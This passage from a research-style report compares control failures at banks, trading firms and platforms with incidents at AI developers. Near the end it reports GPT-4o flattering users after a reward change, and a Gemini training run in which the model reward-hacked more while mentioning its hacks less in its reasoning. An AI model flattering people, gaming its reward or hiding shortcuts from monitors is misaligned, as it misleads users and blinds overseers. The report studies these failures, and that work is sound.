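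The study also suggests that banks do not learn much from their losses. Banks with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, who found that the institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008. A company's past failures may therefore predict future ones better than its organization chart does.

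### When the law requires a risk officer

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a more direct test possible. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used records of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to examine what happened at banks that had to change to comply.

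They compared banks that lacked the required committee or officer in 2010 with banks that already had them. If risk fell equally in both groups, the new committee or officer made no difference. They also compared banks just below and just above the size thresholds, such as $10 billion, because those banks should otherwise be similar.

The committees had no detectable effect on risk by either method. The officers had no detectable effect by the threshold method, and the other method gave weak evidence that they raised risk. Risk fell after the Act passed, but the financial crisis had recently ended, so risk might have fallen anyway.

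This result may not contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, because they measured how much standing a bank's risk managers had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the bank had appointed one at all. A bank that creates the post only because the law requires it may give the new officer no real power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a committee or an officer. But Ellul and Yerramilli's result would also make sense if careful banks had chosen to have strong risk managers and the managers themselves had little effect.

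The experiment covers only banks that were near the thresholds and had not already made these appointments voluntarily. A competent risk officer might make more difference at a larger or more willing bank.

### Chief risk officers and riskier derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives, but no more of older and safer kinds such as futures. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when the bank promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008.

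The researchers propose two explanations. The first is that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by offering to help banks earn more. Pernell told Newswise that they came to see a bank's margin for error as something that "didn't serve shareholders". The second is that the appointment led other managers to relax, because somebody else seemed to be looking after risk.

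The second explanation resembles what happened at Citigroup, where the trader clicked through hundreds of warnings in software that was supposed to catch mistakes. Neither explanation is proven. Banks may have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more credit derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, which is consistent with this. The amount of derivatives a bank holds is also only an indirect measure of control, because a bank can hold many and understand them well. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers but had far less trouble with derivatives, which Pernell describes as a puzzle.

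Together, the three studies give little reason to expect that creating a senior safety post will by itself reduce risk. They fit better with the idea that results depend on the officer's power and on what the company asks the officer to achieve.

### Complexity and operational failures

Operational failures are a better measure of control than share prices or derivatives, though still an imperfect one. *Business complexity and risk management* (Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, 2021) examines these failures at US banks that expanded into new lines of business. In a 2018 talk on this work, Ozdagli and colleagues used the standard definition of operational risk, which covers losses from failed internal processes, people and systems, as well as from outside events. Knight's morning of trading losses and Two Sigma's altered models would both count.

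The researchers chose this measure because the usual ones can mislead. Chernobai and colleagues point out that accounting measures capture a risk only when it turns into a loss, whereas researchers studying management need to know when the company took the risk. Knight's accounts, for example, would assign the whole loss to 2012, although the company had moved the crucial counter in 2005. Measures based on market prices, including the share-price measure that Ellul and Yerramilli used, can mislead because investors do not know all the risks that managers are taking.

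Complexity here means activities outside traditional banking. Complex banks differ from simple ones in many ways, so comparing them directly would show little. But between 1996 and 1999 the United States gradually lifted restrictions on these activities. The change mattered most to banks that the old rules had restricted, and little or not at all to financial companies that the rules had never covered.

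Chernobai and colleagues found that operational failures became more frequent and more costly as banks became more complex. The increase was strongest among the banks that the rules had constrained, especially those that already owned a "Section 20" subsidiary, which let a bank do a limited amount of securities business. If something else in the late 1990s, such as a general rise in fraud or lawsuits, had caused the increase, the other companies should have had a similar one.

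This is the best evidence that a feature of a company causes operational failures, and it agrees with normal accident theory about the dangers of complex interaction. Applying it to a social network or an AI developer is a large extrapolation, because the complexity was in the banks' lines of business, not their software, and the failures included internal fraud and market malpractices. The study also does not show what happens inside a company as it becomes more complex. One plausible answer is that more problems arise that no department is responsible for, because each controls only its own part.

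### Most outages at Google had ordinary causes

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, which collect data, train models and deliver them to the services that use them. They sorted the outages by whether machine learning caused them and by whether spreading the work over many computers caused them.

McGlohon reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that only 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. An outage could belong to both categories, so at least 30% belonged to neither. The usual causes were new software that nobody had checked properly, overloaded machines, and unexpected interactions between systems.

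A company that worries only about what its models have learned would therefore overlook most causes of failure in such a pipeline. This fits the trading cases, in which no model learned anything and the trouble came from an incomplete installation or a missing price. Since most of the causes don't involve learning, companies can borrow many of their safeguards from ordinary software engineering.

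The figures have the same sampling problem as other incident studies, because they describe one pipeline and only the times it failed. They also depend on what counts as an outage. An outage log would not include a feed that promotes quarrels while every server runs normally. Papasian and Underwood's result is therefore stronger evidence about systems that break than about systems that efficiently pursue the wrong objective.

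Faults in the quality of a model's output are harder to assign to anyone. Underwood (2021), who founded the team that keeps Google's machine learning services running, asked fellow engineers in the talk *SRE for ML* who should handle such faults. The developers know what the model is supposed to do, but once a model is stable, the cause is often a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting, which the reliability engineers understand better. Underwood called the question "unsolved."

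*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021), another talk, illustrates the difficulty with an invented online yarn shop. Customers complain of strange recommendations, and revenue falls. An engineer has to talk to customer support, finance, the modelling team, the reliability team and the shop's retail managers before finding the cause. Warm weather has shifted demand to lighter yarn, and the main supplier has run out, so the model is recommending what is left. No single team had enough information to work this out. Underwood adds that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public often notices faults first.

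Shankar and colleagues found through interviews that companies ran their deployed models using on-call rotations and rules that engineers wrote by hand, so effective control depended heavily on how well the people involved worked together. The researchers had expected much of this work to be automated.

### Who can stop a launch?

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives rare evidence on who makes such decisions inside platform companies. It is based on interviews in 2022 with 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviews were about fairness, such as whether a system treats groups of users or creators equally.

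The company's internal legal reviewers arrived early, when engineers asked for data, and told them which information they could not use. One engineer said that if the lawyers objected, "then it is a clear 'no'", and that the lawyers gave their reasons. Internal fairness reviewers usually arrived after the model had gone into live testing, and most of the engineers could choose whether to follow their advice. An engineer said that removing a single input was normally no problem, but that a request that involved a lot of work would need "another broader discussion".

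Incentives contributed to the same result. All 11 spent a tenth or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and testing models. They treated an outage as an emergency but did not respond to unfairness in a service with the same urgency. One engineer was reluctant to apply published remedies to a live system because a large drop in its performance would be "a disaster".

The lawyers' influence came partly from their authority and partly from their guidelines, which engineers praised as clear. Fairness teams sometimes used unfamiliar terms or commented on designs that had since changed. Several engineers wanted these teams to join earlier, which a company could arrange without giving anyone a veto.

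Yan and colleagues interviewed eleven people, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so the sample cannot represent the industry. They did not interview the lawyers or fairness specialists. The lawyers' strongest power was over data, so the interviews do not show that a legal team can stop a finished model. But the pattern fits Facebook's record, where staff who studied the feed could recommend a correction but needed approval to launch it.

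### Six features in the cases so far

The table compares the earlier cases on six features that appear repeatedly in accounts of failure. "Yes" means the record describes the feature clearly, "partly" means it describes a weaker or disputed version, and a dash means nothing is on record, though the feature may have been present. The table includes Tyler Capital, which stopped its own trading system when an undersea cable broke, as a case in which the company kept control.

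| Case | Unclear ownership | Unreviewed changes | Controls stop at team boundaries | Monitoring cannot halt the system | Warnings not acted on | Revenue limits on fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Two Sigma, 2019–2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Facebook's feed change, from 2018 | – | – | – | Partly | Yes | Partly |
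| Facebook's demotion fault, 2021–2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's scam ads, 2024–2025 | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, disputed |
| Seller in the Flash Crash, 2010 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tyler Capital, 2017 (no failure) | No | – | – | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Two Sigma counts as a case where controls stopped at a boundary, because engineers guarded only the code and left the database open. Meta is marked "partly" for boundaries and monitoring because its verification of advertisers in Taiwan did not protect other countries, and because staff reviewed flagged ads from large Chinese agencies only after a delay. For Facebook's feed, the limit on fixes was lost engagement, not lost revenue.

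Two of the failures have no entries for any of the six features. Facebook's engineers knew something was wrong and tried to fix it, and the Flash Crash seller's algorithm worked as designed. A company can apparently avoid all six features and still get a result it does not want, though fuller records might show that some of the features were present in these cases.

The trading firms and the platforms also seem to fail in different ways. Unreviewed changes appear only in the trading cases, and limits on costly fixes appear only at Facebook and Meta. This difference may be due as much to the sources as to the companies. Regulators investigated the trading firms and could demand detailed accounts of how their software had changed. The evidence on Meta came mostly from leaked presentations and messages, which are more likely to cover goals and revenue than who approved a piece of code.

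### Which features have the best evidence

**Controls that stop at team boundaries** are the best-supported predictor of loss of control. Citigroup's case is close to a controlled comparison, because its New York desk already had the block that its London desk lacked. Interactions between systems were a common cause of Google's outages. The study of deregulated banks is consistent with this, since a company with more kinds of business has more boundaries, but the researchers did not measure boundaries directly.

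The next feature is **monitoring that cannot halt the system**. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket by value, and its soft blocks stopped none of it. Both were applied to the same order on the same morning, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. A study of banks by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, adds a little evidence. It found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Reporting to the board gives a risk officer a way around a reluctant executive, though not the power to shut a system down.

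**Unreviewed changes** contributed directly to the failures at Knight and Two Sigma, and poorly checked releases were among the usual causes at Google. The evidence lacks a comparison with companies that review changes carefully. Two Sigma's case also shows that having a procedure is a poor guide to whether a company has control, because the modeler kept making changes after the firm introduced one.

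**Unclear ownership** has weaker support. It explains well why Two Sigma discussed a remedy for three years, and Underwood's unanswered question suggests the problem is common with learned systems. But unclear ownership is easy to find after a failure, when everyone has a reason to say the problem was somebody else's responsibility.

**Revenue limits on fixes** are well documented at only one company, which disputes how binding they were. They are also better evidence that a company is unwilling to fix its system than that it has lost control of it.

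**Warnings not acted on** come last, although they appear in more of the failures than any other feature. People often ignore warnings without disaster, and many of the alerts that clinicians and engineers dismissed in the earlier studies probably needed no action. For routine alerts, the left column of the hypothetical table is probably closer to the truth.

A written finding about a particular gap may predict loss of control better than an ignored alert does. Such findings are much rarer than alerts, and in theirs, Citigroup's auditors and Two Sigma's staff each identified a weakness that later mattered. To learn how well these findings predict failure, a researcher would need to count the companies that left similar ones unresolved for years and never had an accident.

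## Do legal duties to control algorithms work?

Trading firms in the United States, the EU and Britain are legally required to have several of the safeguards that Knight and Citigroup lacked. Since 2023, the EU has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their ranking systems. The trading rules mostly list specific controls, while the platform rules let each company choose its own.

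### What trading firms must do

The SEC adopted the US market access rule in 2010, and Knight assessed itself against it the following year. The rule covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. Under the rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size and apparent duplicates. These financial limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave them to a customer.

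The European standard, RTS 6, is more detailed. Since 2018 it has applied to firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The table compares the US rule with the standard's full text, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| Safeguard | US market access rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Credit or capital thresholds, and checks on price, size and duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages, and on how often a strategy can repeat |
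| Testing before use | Not specified | Tests away from the live system, including under market stress |
| Changes to software | Not specified | A designated person reviews each important change, and the firm records who made and approved it |
| Kill switch | Not specified | The firm can cancel any or all of its waiting orders at once |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | Alerts within five seconds, watched by the trader and an independent risk team |
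| Yearly check | A review, and certification by the chief executive | A self-assessment that senior managers approve |

The limit on repetition addresses Knight's failure directly. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Almost any limit would have stopped Power Peg early. RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and Knight's staff could not work that out that morning.

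Neither rule sets the numerical limits. RTS 6, for example, requires a maximum order value but lets each firm choose it. The standard already applied in 2022 to Citigroup's London broker, which limited single orders but not whole baskets. RTS 6 does not mention baskets. It requires firms to block orders that could breach their own risk thresholds, but software can't enforce a threshold for baskets until someone sets one.

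The chief executive's certificate makes one person responsible for the controls, but its reliability depends on how well the firm has checked them. Knight had produced a certificate before its failure, and the SEC found that certificate defective. In its guidance on the *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, now asks firms whether they test their controls and how they use the results to support the certificate.

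### Ten trading firms in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, complied with RTS 6. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on internal servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, and the better inventories listed each algorithm's purpose, its owner and the people allowed to run it.

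Other safeguards varied more. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Some firms simulated only a narrow range of market conditions, and some tested their algorithms without a written procedure. In some cases, nobody had clearly defined who owned the pre-trade controls. A few self-assessments skipped whole parts of the standard, such as the outsourcing of computer systems.

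The FCA's previous review, in February 2018, asked firms to improve how they documented development and testing, considered the risk of misconduct, and identified which of their trading was algorithmic. The inventories suggest that firms have become better at identifying algorithmic trading. The FCA also found that self-assessments had improved. But some firms still documented their testing poorly, and some considered misconduct mainly after trading had taken place.

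Ten firms are too few to show that the whole industry has adequate limits. If a quarter of all such firms lacked them, a random sample of ten would still miss all of those firms about 6% of the time. The FCA does not report choosing the firms at random or returning to the ones it reviewed in 2018, and it does not describe testing the controls by sending faulty orders. Knight's compliance staff had likewise confirmed in 2011 that the firm's existing controls worked.

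The review also cannot show that the law caused the improvement, because a firm that trades with its own money has a reason to limit errors anyway. The FCA's follow-up was light. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a public request, the FCA disclosed that it had asked two of the ten firms for attestations, formal statements that they were making the required improvements, and had not requested more data since the review.

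### Orders that JPMorgan did not monitor

A firm may have a good control but not apply it to all of its trading. Banks use trade surveillance software to search orders for signs of manipulation, such as spoofing. In June 2021, while setting up trading on a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance was incomplete. According to Katz's *J.P. Morgan Agrees to Pay $200M to Settle CFTC Charges*, the gaps affected at least 30 trading venues, and some dated from 2014. CFTC (2024) found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of client orders on a US exchange.

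The gaps arose because JPMorgan had not configured certain data feeds to send complete records to the surveillance tools, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC sanctions trading oversight gaps*. Software raises no alerts about orders it never receives, and staff would also expect no alerts if nobody were manipulating the market.

Suppose a bank sends 300 million orders to each of ten venues, and its software flags one order in 100,000. Staff should see 30,000 alerts. If nobody ever connected two of the venues to the software, they see about 24,000, which looks normal because it has always been about 24,000. Comparing the number of orders sent with the number the software received would reveal the 600 million missing orders.

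Two US banking regulators fined JPMorgan $250 million and $98.2 million in March 2024, and the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty in May. The bank's lawyers at Davis Polk write in *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million* that the net payment to the CFTC was $100 million, and that JPMorgan reported the problem itself and then found further gaps in its own review.

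The CFTC also notes that in 2020 it settled an investigation of the bank's surveillance failures between 2008 and 2016. Some of the newly discovered gaps therefore existed throughout the last years of that investigation, but neither the bank nor the regulator had found them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children, and consider how their ranking systems contribute. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. The DSA also requires them to explain the main factors in their rankings and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up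 to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year. The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024, and most came from large accounting firms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY also agreed with Meta that interpreting the law's ambiguous terms was Meta's job, so parts of EY's audit of Facebook relied on standards Meta had set itself.

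Auditors could confirm that a setting existed and that it worked when they tried it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY changed YouTube's settings and saw the recommendations change. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommendation system. TikTok then received a negative conclusion, while other platforms passed with evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no stronger.

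Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods borrowed from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a ranking system keeps learning from new data, and its engineers keep testing changes. A platform's own account of its system may also be wrong. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues recommend using simulated users to test what a feed does over time. But they read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

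### How X changed auditors

Many auditors also declined to judge a platform's risk assessment if the Commission was already investigating it, saying that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give an opinion, finding that X had not properly assessed how its ranking system affected systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

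Average audit results improved in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and that auditors gave no negative opinions on ranking systems. KPMG is a DSA auditor, and the percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. X had no negative opinions on individual duties after it replaced its auditor, FTI, so the change of auditor contributed to the apparent improvement. KPMG also found that platforms still disclosed too little about how they weight the factors in their rankings.

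### Does TikTok's paperwork match its feed?

Before the first audits, a think tank called interface warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their existing practices look legitimate. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment is the strongest support for this concern, because it identified a real risk but offered little evidence that TikTok had reduced it.

The risk is that a feed harms someone by repeatedly showing them videos on a theme such as sadness or dieting, even if each video is harmless alone. TikTok's main remedy, which it calls dispersion, is software that breaks up runs of similar videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the risk assessment does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The assessment rates the broader category of risk as medium-high before the company's measures and medium after them.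 The lower rating relied partly on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok had removed, but dispersion deals with videos that the rules allow. TikTok also counted how many people used its safety tools, which does not show whether the tools changed what they saw.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that an internal review found TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing this holdout group with everyone else could have given TikTok better evidence of whether the changes worked, although the exclusion also left those users without the protection.

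The Commission tested the feed instead of relying on TikTok's assessment. Its investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and an official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission announced these preliminary findings on 6 November 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, and TikTok can still challenge them. If the Commission is right, TikTok correctly identified the danger in its assessment but overestimated how well the remedy worked.

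Even so, the reports had some value. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* welcomed them as a step forward in transparency, since no earlier law had required such assessments. The Commission could also point out that TikTok had identified some of the risks itself. Albert notes that the duty to assess risks before launching an important feature has affected at least one product, TikTok's Lite Rewards programme, which the company withdrew from the EU after failing to do the assessment.

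When the European Commission issued its preliminary finding on Meta's scam ads on 3 December 2026, it had not yet fined any platform for how its feed ranks posts. Its 2025 fine against X did not cover ranking. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest DSA penalty up to then, for failing to stop sales of illegal goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). That month it also found fault with addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, including personalized recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

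Trading firms' self-assessments improved over seven years, which is some evidence that such laws work. Platforms may improve too, since the DSA's duties are only about three years old. But the FCA's review gives a reason to doubt that time alone will be enough. The firms did best where RTS 6 requires a particular control, such as a limit on order size. They were less consistent in testing whether an algorithm might contribute to disorderly trading, where the standard sets a goal and leaves the method to the firm. Most of the DSA's duties on ranking also set a goal and leave the method to the platform.

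### Why limits are easier to write for orders than for feeds

Software can compare an order's price and size with limits before the order leaves the firm. A single order can be clearly wrong, whoever sent it, and staff can resend an order that the software blocked by mistake. Even this simple check needs accurate data, as Citigroup learned when a price was missing, and it misses harm that builds up from many ordinary orders, like those in the Flash Crash.

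Harm from a feed usually builds up over many videos. The videos in the Commission's investigation broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Watching ten sad videos may harm one person but not another, and software first has to identify which videos are sad.

Suppose a law allows at most 3 sad videos in any 20. A user's 1,000 candidate videos include 200 sad ones, and the platform's software labels 180 of them as sad. The ranking system shows 3 labelled videos and fills the other 17 places from the unlabelled ones. If this user watches sad videos longest, the 20 sad videos the software missed will score highest among the unlabelled ones. All 20 videos in the feed could then be sad, while the platform would have recorded only 3.

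Lawmakers could instead restrict which signals the ranking system uses. Martin reports that the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. An inspector could check that more easily than a child's state of mind, but a platform might comply by adding one other signal and giving it almost no weight.

Regulators and a company can set numerical limits on an algorithm's results if they can agree on how to measure them. Meta's settlement over housing ads set such limits, but they took about six months to negotiate and covered only one type of ad.

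## Have AI developers had the same failures?

A company that trains a language model also has to turn what it wants into numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training is therefore an optimizer, and the score is its objective. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google have all described occasions since 2025 when they got behaviour they did not want. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are less independent than the SEC's reconstruction of Knight's failure.

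### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of giving good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

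OpenAI trains its models using a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as the points for likes and comments shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

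OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a restaurant. The model could answer candidly that the user's savings would last four months, or it could flatter the user by praising their courage. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Three separate training changes each move 12% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

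| Changes made | Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One | 12% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Two | 24% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Three | 36% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

A team that tested any one of the changes alone would find that the candid answer still scored well above the flattering one. With all three changes, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, which is enough to make the model more flattering because training compares such answers repeatedly. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them into one model. Its early assessment was that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own but may have added to the sycophancy once combined with the others. The other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users.

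### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked the model in four ways before the launch. It generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also had long conversations with it, which they called "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

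This was a vaguer warning than the one Citigroup's auditors gave. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company went with favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

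The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. Short tests also tend to miss slow harm. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

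OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives along with each user's messages, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Facebook was still debating corrections two years after its 2018 feed change. OpenAI's task was easier because it could go back to a recent version, and publishers had not spent years adapting to the new one.

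The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' judgement more weight, run a trial phase for volunteers, and explain each update's known limitations when announcing it. A specific test for sycophancy would probably have caught the April fault. Giving testers' judgement more weight would have helped only if somebody had been willing to stop a launch because the model seemed slightly off.

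### A repair that exposed another fault at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the software that runs the models, rather than to what the models had learned.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others. The second fault,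 a wrong setting, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third had a longer history. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, a word or piece of a word, from a list of probable ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. Sculley and colleagues had warned of this kind of dependency at Google, and an engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues gave it as the reason for leaving old filters in place.

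Unlike Knight, Anthropic checked its changes. It ran standard tests and released new software to small groups first, but the tests did not detect the decline. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 90% correctly on the right server and 50% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, the expected score falls from 900 to about 897. Chance alone typically moves the score by nine or ten points. If 16% go to the wrong server, the expected score falls to 836, a drop that is easy to see, but only if the test questions are routed the same way as customers' requests.

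Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which further reduces the effect on test scores. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the change they had made that day. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems customers use.

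The company denies ever lowering quality to cope with demand. Outsiders cannot verify that, but the company replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient, which is consistent with the denial.

### Grok's instructions

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began giving people on X answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI published the statement the next day, after reversing the change.

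xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Two incidents in three months suggest that its review process depended on people choosing to follow it, like Two Sigma's ticket system. xAI promised to prevent staff from changing the prompt without review, to publish Grok's prompts, and to have a team on duty at all hours, Cheddar reported. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a chance to notice a bad change. A review requirement does less, because a reviewer can approve a bad change: The Decoder also reports that xAI had to reverse changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses.

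A prompt is plain text, so changing it takes far less work than retraining a model. This made it easy for one person to alter Grok's behaviour, and also easy to undo the damage. OpenAI relied on this too when it used a new prompt to restrain GPT-4o on the Sunday night before the rollback.

### When Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might alter a test so that its faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

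Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions reflect the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that the penalty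 caused the rise in hacking.

The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the accident was closer to an unplanned experiment than to Anthropic's or xAI's failures. Google used it to illustrate why the company does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Cheng points to a related gap in detection. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when the model came out.

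### Agents that got around access controls

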